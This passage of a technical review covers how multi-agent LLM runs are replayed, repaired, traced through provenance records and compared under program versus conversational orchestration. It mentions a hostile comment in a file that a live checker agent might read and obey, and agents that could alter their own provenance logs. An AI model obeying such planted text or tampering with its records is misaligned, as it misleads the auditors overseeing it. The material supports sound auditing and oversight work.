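
Replaying a whole run from its record would remove the second and third causes, because nothing would run live. But it would always reproduce the recorded failure, so it couldn't show whether a repair works.

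The researchers mainly wanted to test repairs. They gave three methods up to three complete reruns each. One simply reran the task, one first showed the agents their failed answer and asked them to reflect on it, and one added a critic's advice. Three other methods got one attempt each, in which the researchers replayed the run to a chosen step and asked the model to reconsider there. The table gives the share of failures that each method repaired.

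| Method | Attempts | AG2 | CrewAI | Magentic-One | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Up to 3 | 8.19% | 3.80% | 8.84% | 6.90% |
| Rerun with reflection | Up to 3 | 4.68% | 2.17% | 6.08% | 4.29% |
| Rerun with a critic | Up to 3 | 4.09% | 2.72% | 4.42% | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step | 1 | 0.58% | 1.63% | 1.66% | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | 2.34% | 4.89% | 3.87% | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step | 1 | 16.37% | 25.00% | 18.78% | 20.15% |

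The last method used fixed rules and a model to look for symptoms such as repeated actions or an ignored error, then described them in the repair prompt. It succeeded about three times as often as rerunning, but replay alone doesn't explain this, since replaying to a random step succeeded only 3.73% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing a better step and how much from giving better advice. CrewAI, the closest of the three frameworks to an orchestration program, gained the most from targeted repair, but the frameworks differ in too many ways to attribute this to its structure.

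Some of the reruns succeeded by luck. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In one rerun, the agents never found the weather records but still gave the correct answer, 30%, which they said they had based on general patterns. Reruns can also fail by chance. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that anyone has fixed a fault, and a failed rerun is weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

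SymTrace's guarantee for the replayed part depends on four conditions:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
2. The framework's own code always does the same thing with the same inputs.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The software checks each request against the record before it returns the saved response.

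### Changing one part of a recorded run

The Chronicle system (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded failures to test new code. In one example, a customer asks to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent mistakes the dollar amount for a share count and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. Chronicle returns the model's recorded decision and runs the new tool live, which shows whether the limit would have stopped the sale. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

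They tried it on six such incidents that they wrote themselves. In all six, the test failed with the unsafe tool and passed with the repaired one. A test that returned recorded results for everything, including the tool, gave the same verdict on both versions because it never ran the tool's code. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The cut-point tests flagged 51 of the changed versions and the fully recorded tests flagged none. None of the other 141 versions would have let the recorded unsafe action through. Most of the changes affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input the same, so one incident can test only a little of a tool's behavior.

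Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row, but ordinary code stood in for the models, so this is evidence only that the replay mechanism works. Chronicle can't yet handle parallel tool calls. It matches calls to saved responses by name and count, so the third call to a checker gets the third saved response. If a new version of the permission audit checked the same forty files in a different order, Chronicle could return one file's finding for another, and its count of calls would still be correct.

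*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step that caused a failure. It keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model decide again at that step, and lets the run continue to the end. It does this many times for each step and measures how often the bad outcome occurs. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

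This definition can conflict with the one in the Who&When test, which attributes a failure to the earliest step where a correction could have made the run succeed. If a checker misreads a file and the lead agent later repeats the mistake, Who&When attributes the failure to the checker's step, whereas Shah's method attributes it to the lead agent's step if the lead agent often avoids the mistake when it decides again. Both answers are reasonable, so an auditor assigning responsibility should know which definition the software uses.

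Some failures require mistakes at two steps. For example, a false finding reaches the permission audit's report only if a checker makes a mistake and a challenger fails to refute it. To divide responsibility in such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure that needed two mistakes, it assigned the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and an irrelevant third step almost none. Shah tested accuracy only on simulations like this one, where the right answer was known in advance.

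### Replay without an orchestration program

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built around a log that software can only add to. It has no orchestration program. Instead, each piece of the system waits for a certain kind of event, such as a new research question, and responds by adding more events. In a demonstration, ActiveGraph investigated three fictional companies for an investor. The run took 671 events, including 103 model calls. The model responses were recorded in advance, so anyone who runs the demonstration gets the same log.

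ActiveGraph matches each model call by a short code, or hash, computed from the whole request, including the prompt, the model's name and the tool definitions. It can replay a log in two ways:

- **Permissive replay** returns saved responses wherever the requests match. If someone has edited a prompt, it makes a fresh call and adds the response to the new run.
- **Strict replay** compares every event with the original and stops with an error at the first difference.

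A developer who wants to try a new prompt needs the permissive mode. It also lets the developer copy a 200-step run up to step 150, change one setting and run only the remaining steps. For a disputed report, strict replay is safer because permissive replay could mix old findings with new verdicts without warning.

The systems differ in how closely they check a request before they return a recorded result:

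| System | What has to match | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The prompt, in order of starting | That subagent and all later ones run again |
| Temporal | The activity's type and identifier | An error |
| SymTrace | The request's position and content | The replay stops |
| Chronicle | The call's name and count | An error |
| ActiveGraph, permissive | The whole request | A fresh call |
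| ActiveGraph, strict | The whole request and every event | An error |

### What the program adds

SymTrace can replay AG2's conversations, and ActiveGraph can replay runs that no program directs, so replay isn't an advantage unique to orchestration programs. Software can record the responses of a conversation's lead agent just as it can record any other model's. A replay of the conversational audit would repeat, word for word, the lead agent's message that it is skipping the folder with the shared permission test.

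A program also lets software recompute the decisions between the model calls. In the conversation, the lead agent's choice of six suspects is one of the recorded responses, so a replay repeats the choice but can't confirm that it followed from the forty reports. In the program, a line of code makes the choice, and the replay runs that line again on the forty findings. If it selects seven suspects, the auditor knows that the code or the record has changed since the original run.

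A developer can also test a correction to that code on old results. If the developer adds the line that lists files whose checkers failed, and the program returns that list with the report, no prompt changes. Replay software could therefore run the corrected program on last month's results and identify the missing file without any model calls. Claude Code's own relaunch wouldn't do this, because it reruns everything from the failed checker onward. To test a new instruction to a lead agent in a conversation, the developer would need fresh model calls from that point on, and their outputs could vary.

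Both benefits depend on how many decisions are in code. If a subagent chooses which files to review again, that choice is a recorded response, just as in the conversation.

### What recordings miss and what they expose

The files agents read and change often aren't in the record. If the software saves each tool's output, an auditor can see the text of `orders.js` as the checker saw it. But to resume a run live from the middle, someone has to restore all the files as they were at that moment. A version identifier recovers the code from before the run but not the edits agents made during it. Agents can lose track of these edits even within a single run. When a subagent stalls in Claude Code, a new attempt starts without the old one's transcript, but any files the old one changed stay changed.

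Replay doesn't repeat effects on the outside world either. As Luan and colleagues point out, a saved message confirming that a tool created an object doesn't recreate the object. If the next step runs live and needs the object, it will fail for a reason unrelated to the original run. For many actions, such as sending emails, it's better that replay doesn't repeat them. Resuming a run, however, can repeat actions that should happen only once. If each checker in the permission audit opened a ticket for the developers, relaunching after one failure could produce dozens of duplicates.

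A live step can also be dangerous. The hostile comment in `orders.js` is harmless in a full replay, because no model reads it. But if the replay goes live just after a checker has opened the file, a live model with working tools will read the comment. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a sandbox during such tests.

Recordings can be incomplete in the very cases an auditor needs. In the financial experiments, the software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed between runs and left the lists of tool outputs empty. Khatchadourian could still compare the tool names in those cases but not the outputs.

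Complete recordings can expose private data because they copy every prompt, tool argument and result. If a checker opened `.env`, anyone allowed to replay the run could read the passwords in it. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves anything and keeps the structure that its tests need. Systems that match new requests to recorded ones by content would have to remove the same secrets from the new requests, or the match would fail. Removing secrets can also destroy evidence. If a checker had emailed a password to an attacker, a record with the password blanked out might show the email but not the leak. Replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "database password", would let an auditor follow it through the run without being able to use it.

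## Can a result be traced to what produced it?

The developer who disputes last month's finding about `orders.js` needs to know only which version of the file the checker read, what it quoted, and whether a challenger examined the quotation. To find these facts quickly, without replaying the whole permission audit, the developer needs a record of provenance.

Prospective provenance describes the planned steps, and retrospective provenance records what happened. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to scientific workflows. The audit's eleven lines are prospective provenance, and its trace contains retrospective provenance. An auditor needs both, because only comparing them shows that a run with 39 findings should have had 40.

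### The PROV model

In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a shared vocabulary for provenance records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a prompt, a finding or one version of a file.
- An **activity** takes place over time and uses or generates entities. One checker's work on one file is an activity.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

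Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity or *was derived from* another entity, and an agent *acted on behalf of* another agent. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates this with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The record links the chart to a step that grouped the figures by region, and that step to a government data set. It also identifies the person who did the work and the company that person worked for.

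A PROV record of the disputed finding could look like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | `orders.js` (version a1f3), the checker's prompt | Finding: test missing, with a quotation | Checker 23 |
| Challenge | `orders.js` (version a1f3), a prompt containing the quotation | Verdict: not refuted | Challenger 4 |
| Filter | All suspected findings and their verdicts | List of surviving findings | The program |
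| Report | List of surviving findings | Report | Writer |

The subagents acted on behalf of the lead agent, which acted on behalf of the user. The record also includes the program as an entity, which PROV calls a plan, so it can hold both the intended steps and the actual ones.

The developer can read the table from the bottom up. If `orders.js` is no longer at version a1f3, someone has edited it since the audit, so a new run that doesn't flag the file isn't evidence that the old finding was wrong.

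The last row is less precise than the others. The writer received all the surviving findings in one prompt, so the record links each sentence of the report only to the whole list. Ordinary code could fix this by copying each finding, with its identifier and quotation, into the report and leaving only the introduction to the writer.

### Packaging the record

Scientific workflow systems have standard ways to store such records with the files they describe. CWLProv (2019) saves a run of a Common Workflow Language workflow as a research object that contains the workflow, its inputs and outputs, and a PROV record of the steps. Workflow Run RO-Crate (2024) isn't tied to one workflow language. It saves a run as an RO-Crate, a folder with a metadata file that describes its contents, and can describe the run as a whole or step by step. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points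 out that it can also describe individual computations that nobody planned as a workflow. This makes it usable for agents that choose their steps as they go.

With packages like these, someone can still forward the report without its provenance. The system in *TRACEs* (2026) avoids this by writing the provenance into each output file.

### Adding prompts and decisions

The command, version and inputs explain most of an ordinary scientific tool's output, but explaining a model's decision takes more information. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's version and settings, the exact input, any estimate of confidence, the rule that turned the output into an action, and the action itself. In the permission audit, that rule is in the code, which keeps a finding if `missing` is true.

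*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover most of this. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each of the agent's tool calls as an activity. Each model call is a separate activity, linked to the prompt and model it used and the response it generated. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the record links the two. To capture this, a developer adds one line above each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves them.

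Souza and colleagues' demonstration is based on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, a scoring step rates them, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice could affect the rest of the part. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished, so they used a workflow that imitates the process.

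Five example queries would follow the links in the record. One starts from a surprising decision and retrieves the prompt and response behind it. Another traces a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to every later decision that used it. A third is meant to retrieve the "reasoning behind the decision", but it can return only the reasons the model stated.

The paper gives no figure for how much recording slows the work. Flowcept, the underlying software, holds records in memory and sends them in batches to limit interference. Storing and searching the records also takes resources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dozens of calls, several subagents and thousands of documents produce a graph that is slow to query while agents wait for an answer. It suggests keeping full records for risky actions and summaries for the rest.

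People may also need help to search such a graph. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza and colleagues had models turn plain-language questions into database queries. On 20 test questions, GPT-4 averaged 0.97 out of 1 with detailed guidance about the data and 0.06 with only basic instructions, though GPT-4 itself was the judge. In a live test on ethanol, a scientist asked how many atoms were in the parent molecule. The model answered 81 instead of nine because it had also counted the atoms in all the fragments. It gave this wrong answer from a correct record, so an auditor should check the query as well as the answer.

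### Why, why not and what was affected

Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, connect the plan and the record more tightly. They draw the agent's work as a process diagram, in a notation that companies use for business procedures, and software executes the diagram directly. Every recorded action carries the identifier of its box in the diagram. In their test, an agent repairs a small Python project whose tests fail. Ready-made queries then answer three questions:

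- **Why did this happen?** The query lists the actions that led up to an event, with their tools and outcomes.
- **Why didn't this happen?** The query finds blocked actions and the rule responsible, for example "policy: no network commands".
- **What was affected?** The query finds other actions that used the same file.

The queries took about 13, 31 and 13 milliseconds on small graphs. Aryan and Ekaputra haven't yet tested whether the answers are accurate or help developers.

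The answers also imply more than the links can support. The "why" query follows a link from each action to the one immediately before it. In PROV, that link means one activity used something the other generated, but here it mostly records order, so the query returns more of a chronology than an explanation. Likewise, an action that opened an edited file may not have depended on the edit.

"Why not" is the most useful of the three for an auditor, but it covers only actions that an agent attempted and a policy blocked. A user might ask why the permission audit didn't flag `refunds.js`. The checker may have cleared the file or failed, or a challenger may have refuted the finding. Software can tell these cases apart only if the record keeps failed calls and refuted findings, which the program itself discards.

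### Rerunning only what depends on a change

A record of dependencies can also determine what to rerun. Claude Code's relaunch rule goes by starting order, so one failed checker causes every later checker to run again. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose an alternative they call execution lineage. Each step declares which earlier results it may read, and the software computes an identity for the step:

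*k*ᵥ = *h*(*σ*ᵥ, *x*ᵥ, {*k*ᵤ})

Here *σ*ᵥ is the definition of step *v*, *x*ᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and the *k*ᵤ are the identities of the steps it directly depends on. The function *h* condenses them into one code. If the code matches a saved one, the software restores the saved result. If something upstream changes, the codes of all the steps that depend on it change, and only those steps run again.

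In the permission audit, a failure in the third checker would then require rerunning only that checker, not the other 39. The writer would run again only if the list of surviving findings changed. If the inputs included a hash of each file's contents, an edit to `orders.js` would also trigger a new check. Claude Code compares prompts, so it would miss that edit.

Rosen and Rosen tested the idea on a memo about whether a health system should offer more remote appointments. The memo depended on a chain of documents, including evidence on costs, a set of criteria and an implementation plan. In one task, new material about recruiting staff arrived. The memo didn't depend on that material, so the right response was to leave the memo alone. In the other task, someone edited the criteria to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year and include controls on use. The right response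 was to update the plan and the memo without changing the evidence.

In the two baselines, GPT-5.2 received the old memo and all the current material and updated the memo. In one of them, it also received a description of what had changed. Each set-up ran three times per task.

| | Model updates the memo | Model also told what changed | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated change** | | | |
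| Memo preserved exactly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recruiting material entered the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| **Edited criteria** | | | |
| New requirement in the memo | Always | Always | Always |
| Consistency with the other documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
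| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The baselines rewrote the memo because they were asked to update it and had plausible material in context, but nothing showed which documents the memo was based on. Telling the model that the recruiting documents had changed didn't help, because that didn't show whether the change affected the memo. Under execution lineage, the software checks this in the graph and never asks the model to rewrite an unaffected memo.

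That makes exact preservation nearly automatic, because the software restores a saved copy. The baselines' consistency scores also depend partly on their task, which was to produce a new memo, not to maintain the documents behind it. Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, acknowledge that a loop with better tracking of its work could narrow the gap. A conversational agent that received the same graph would be a fairer comparison.

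This also works only if the graph is correct. Staff shortages could plausibly affect a plan for more appointments. If the graph had wrongly left out that link, the software would have preserved an outdated memo just as exactly. An orchestration program already contains much of the graph.

### Which input made the difference?

The record shows that checker 23 received all of `orders.js`, including the hostile comment, but not whether the comment affected the answer. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

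*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the links in an agent's record by where they come from. Software can log that a checker opened a file, but a person or a model has to infer afterwards that the file changed the checker's answer, for example by removing part of the file and running the checker again. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as citations, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. The paper also distinguishes influence from support. A hostile comment in a file may cause a checker to report no problems, but the comment isn't evidence that the file has none.

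Removing the comment and rerunning the checker several times would be a reasonable test. Automated versions of this test, known as context attribution, estimate how much each passage in a prompt contributed to the output. They can go wrong when the model has already learned what a passage says, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They compared four methods' rankings of the same passages before and after training a model on some of that material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A checker might have learned in training that a popular web framework tests permissions automatically. Deleting the framework's documentation from the prompt might then change nothing, even though the documentation supports the answer.

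*LMLineage* (2026) describes a faster method that matches each sentence of an agent's output to similar passages in its context, taking about a second per turn. The matches can show a reader where to look, but similar wording doesn't prove that a passage influenced the output.

An orchestration program can reduce the number of inputs that might have influenced a result, though it doesn't show which of them did. A challenger that receives one quotation and one path has far fewer possible influences than a lead agent with forty reports in its context.

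### Links the variables miss

If checker 5 saves notes in the project folder and checker 9 reads them, a graph built from the program's variables won't show the link, because the program passed nothing between the two. The memory note that led Dhruv and colleagues' agents to skip a file was this kind of link.

Brueckner and colleagues' research assistant, K-Dense BYOK, is meant to capture such links by monitoring the agent's actions. For every tool call, it logs the inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written, with a hash of each file's contents. If a file later changes, the software marks any notebook entry that cites the old version. In the permission audit, the same method would mark the finding about `orders.js` as out of date once someone edited the file.

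Watching works well when a tool names the file it opens. A command is harder to watch because it can run a script that touches many files. K-Dense BYOK compares the folder before and after the command, and labels a change "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made it. This comparison finds changed files but misses files that the script only read. Older tools that trace every file a program opens would catch those too. K-Dense BYOK also doesn't watch its subagents directly. It reconstructs their work from their own records, and may hash files some time after the subagents wrote them.

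Outside services leave a different gap, because software can record the query it sends to a database and the reply it receives, but not the state of the database that produced the reply. If a service keeps its own records, they may be incompatible with those of other services. *ProvCards* (2026) lists incompatible and fragmented records among the main obstacles in scientific workflows.

### Incomplete and altered records

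A provenance record is weak evidence in a dispute if the party under suspicion can edit it. K-Dense BYOK gives its agent no tool for writing to the provenance log, but the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. The agent can run commands, so it could presumably edit the log that way.

One common protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the latest hash to detect the change. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes sealed records of agent runs whose links follow PROV. Such protection still seems rare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

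A sealed log can also be incomplete or wrong. If the software never recorded that checker 12 opened a second file, that fact will be missing from the sealed log. A checker's mistaken finding can be sealed too, and the hash will be intact even though the finding is false.

### Provenance without a program

Most of this recording also works when agents coordinate through conversation. PROV-AGENT captures tool and model calls whether or not a program orchestrated them, and K-Dense BYOK tracks an agent that chooses its own steps. In the conversational version of the permission audit, either system could record which file each checker read and what it reported.

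An ordinary log may be enough to rebuild some of the links between a result and what produced it. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) looks for identifiers, file names and web addresses that appear in one tool's output and again in a later call. It stores weaker matches, such as shared terms, as candidates, and a model can propose corrections. The resulting graph keeps these kinds of evidence separate, so a reader can tell an exact match from a guess. On a physics problem, the graph showed which constants fed into an intermediate result and which later calculations reused that result. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links in ten traces by hand to test the method but haven't yet published accuracy figures.

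In a conversation, results are hardest to trace through the lead agent. Once its context holds forty reports, a PROV record has to list all of them as inputs to everything it writes next. If the lead agent repeats a checker's quotation in its prompt to a challenger, AgentTrails could match the two exactly, but if it paraphrases the quotation, the link is a guess. With orchestration code, the program copies the quotation into the prompt, so the link is certain.

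A conversation may also have no prospective provenance to compare with the record. But the log includes the search that returned the forty paths, so an auditor could still look for any path that no checker used.

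## Do programs and conversations behave differently when compared directly?

A direct comparison would run the permission audit twice, with the same model, tools and files, and change only whether a program or the lead agent chose each step. Several experiments from 2026 made similar comparisons on other tasks. They mostly measured accuracy, cost and how much results varied between runs, so any advantage for auditors is an inference from those figures.

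### Translating COBOL

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of using a single agent to translate programs into Python from COBOL, a language still used in decades-old bank and government software. In one, a pipeline written by people controlled when to apply the agent's code, validate it, test it and try again. In the other, the model chose which tools to use, in what order, how to respond to failures and when to stop. Both versions used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs.

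The source programs came from a standard test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. Lwin and Kumar translated each one repeatedly and reported four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original.
- **Success rate** is the share of runs whose translation passes every test.
- **5th percentile** is the accuracy that all but the worst 5% of runs reach.
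- **Worst tenth** is the average accuracy of the worst 10% of runs.

| Model | Who controls the steps | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pipeline | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Pipeline | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
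| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Pipeline | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

The pipeline was slightly more accurate and did better in its worst runs, but the model produced a perfect translation more often. These results are compatible. Suppose ten runs have 100 tests each. If two runs fail one test each, 80% of runs are perfect and accuracy is 99.8%. If one run fails ten tests and the rest pass them all, 90% of runs are perfect but accuracy is only 99%.

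The two approaches are close in quality, and Lwin and Kumar recommend the pipeline for structured work like this. But the success-rate gaps, at 1.6 to 3.4 points, are the largest in the table, and a bank that needs every test to pass might prefer the model's control. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of its test counts are inconsistent. It lists 154 total failures for the pipeline but 201 for one group of programs alone.

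The difference in cost is much clearer. For the more complex groups of programs, a successful translation often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens when the model was in control, compared with roughly 400,000 to 700,000 with the pipeline. Lwin and Kumar report a saving of up to 3.5 times. In the group with the widest gap, a successful translation cost more than $140 with the model in control and about $40 with the pipeline.

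An auditor would most like to know how often repeated runs made the same tool calls in the same order. Lwin and Kumar list this as a measure but report no figure for it. They say the pipeline's sequence is identical by design, although some stages depend on whether the agent has changed a file, which the model's output can affect. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents that chose their own steps produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs.

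### When the whole procedure fits in the prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found that external control made results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a customer-service agent, and another copy of Claude played the customer. The researchers drew a flowchart for each of three procedures: booking travel (14 steps), troubleshooting Zoom (14 steps) and processing insurance claims (55 steps).

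In one version, LangChain's LangGraph framework tracked the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. In the other, the model received the whole flowchart and kept track of its own place. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure. A model then scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less on task completion counted as a failure.

| | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
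|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with LangGraph | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Failures with the flowchart in the prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Tokens per conversation with LangGraph | 17,645 | 12,517 | 42,876 |
| Tokens per conversation with the flowchart in the prompt | 27,687 | 21,429 | 68,132 |

The judge was also Claude, which might be biased toward Claude's unconstrained style, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. GPT-4.1 also rated the flowchart version higher for completing the task, using information accurately and staying consistent, but the gap in how natural the conversations sounded mostly disappeared.

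However, this was not a clean test of code against a model, because the model chose the route in both versions. The main difference was how much of the procedure it could see. At every fork in the flowchart, LangGraph made a separate call to the model to choose a branch. Some of those calls sent insurance claims down the wrong branch, and the error carried through every later step. Dennis and colleagues didn't test a program that showed the model the whole flowchart at each step, or one that chose branches with ordinary code, as the permission audit does.

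One of their examples is also weaker than it looks. They blame LangGraph for losing the fact that a travel budget was per person. But in the excerpt they print, the customer first described the €2600 as the total for four people and then said it was per person, so the agent had no clear per-person budget to lose track of.

Dennis and colleagues limit their conclusion to conversations that follow a known procedure short enough to fit in the prompt. Only one agent served the customer, and it used no outside tools. They accept that orchestration may still help with weaker models, with tools that change outside systems, or when different steps need different models.

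LangGraph's separate routing calls might still help an auditor, because each one records where a claim changed direction. A model that tracks its own place in a flowchart doesn't have to output which step it is following. Dennis and colleagues didn't test whether the separate calls make mistakes easier to find.

### A loop in ordinary code

*LLM-as-Code* argues the opposite. If a model decides every step, a wrong decision becomes more likely as the task gets longer, and a loop in ordinary code avoids this. But the model calls inside the loop can still go wrong, as in the permission audit.

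The evidence comes from an agent that operates a computer through its screen, using a main loop of about 150 lines of Python. The agent was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with at most 15 steps, it completed 93.5% of the browser tasks and 80.0% of those involving several applications. The same model's entry on the public leaderboard had 100 steps and completed 78.5% and 60.2%, respectively.

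The gaps are large, but the leaderboard entry used different software and prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the loop. *LLM-as-Code* also concedes that model control may work better for open-ended research with no known stages.

### Models that write their own control programs

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a design that gives the model more control than Claude Code's workflows do. Fixed software normally sets what a model sees at the start of each turn. In O'Connor's design, everything the model writes is a program, and that program makes the tool calls, selects what stays in the context window and starts the next turn. The programs are written in SPELL, a language O'Connor designed for the purpose, which the models had to learn from their instructions.

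Three games tested whether GPT-5.4 could write programs that delegate to copies of itself:

- In an auction, the program collects three sealed bids and picks the highest. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 8 of 8 trials.
- In a game of telephone, each copy rephrases a sentence and passes it on. It succeeded in 4 of 8.
- In twenty questions, copies of the model try to guess a secret. It succeeded in 7 of 8.

A harder version used asynchronous delegation, in which a program starts other agents without waiting for each to finish. GPT-5.4 managed this in 9 of 24 trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 22.

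The models hardly ever delegated on ordinary tasks. O'Connor found only two attempts, both probably harmful, and telling the agent to use several agents didn't help. The benchmark results therefore compare two ways of running a single agent. The table compares SPELL with Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, both using GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark and reasoning effort | SPELL | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
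| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), high | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs), medium | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 |
| SWE-bench Lite, high | 171 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents), medium | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps), medium | 42.1% | 63.2% |

SPELL came close to Codex CLI on the coding tasks but did much worse on AppWorld. The comparison probably favours Codex CLI, because it is a mature product and OpenAI may have trained the model with it in mind. SPELL used far fewer tokens, about 7 million against 51 million on Terminal-Bench at medium effort, partly because its programs discarded tool results they no longer needed.

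That saving makes the record harder to interpret. In an ordinary conversation, an auditor can usually assume that the model could still see an earlier result, but with SPELL the auditor would need to know exactly what each program kept.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two forms of delegation. In Pi, a programming agent, the lead agent called subagents as individual tools, while in a recursive language model (RLM) it wrote Python that called them. The researchers averaged scores over eight benchmarks, most with very long inputs.

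| Model | Subagents called as tools | Subagents called from code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (weaker) | 19.0 | 15.3 |

Code helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, but even the stronger model scored lower with code on one benchmark of very long documents (51.4 against 61.6). It called a subagent in only 43% of its runs with code, and a third of those runs hit the limit of 40 turns. After the researchers trained it on about 9,500 example runs, it delegated in 97% of runs, hit the limit in 1% and averaged 58.5. DynaFlow's lead agent also needed training before its programs helped on most of the benchmarks Li and colleagues used.

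Like DynaFlow's lead agent, though, an RLM splits its plan across several programs. The trained model averaged 6.5 turns, so an auditor would have to read several pieces of code and the outputs between them.

Writing code to delegate can also make a model much less accurate. In *DAR* (2026), on a task that required applying an airline's rules, GPT-5.1 was right 88.9% of the time in an ordinary agent loop, 86.3% when it answered directly, and 12.5% as an RLM.

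### Writing the code once

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write a program once, which a business can then run thousands of times. People supply tested templates, and the model fills in a function of 20 to 50 lines. Before anyone uses the code, software checks it for security flaws and type errors, runs it on examples and compares the results with known correct answers.

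In one test, the system had to turn each of 400 requests into the right function call. It produced correct code for 384. The code for the other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong values, which showed up only when the outputs were compared with known answers.

The accepted code gave the same output for the same input 100% of the time, compared with 95% for direct calls to the model. This is nearly guaranteed, because the finished code called no model. But code that calls no model does badly on messy material. On 5,680 scanned invoices, code that searched for text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. Code that called a model to read each invoice got 80.0%, the same as calling the model directly, but did better on line items (80.4% against 74.5%) and took less than half as long.

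Trooskens and colleagues claim "full auditability" because every decision traces to a line of code. In their example, a model reads a patient's chart and records facts such as a diabetes diagnosis, and code then approves or denies a drug. An auditor could see which rule led to a denial. But if the model missed the diagnosis, the code would apply the correct rule to an incomplete record, and the auditor would have to go back to the chart to find the error.

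The code may also be hard to read, though the researchers didn't ask anyone to audit it. Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, averaged 23.8, compared with 8 for human-written code.

### Predictability or adaptation

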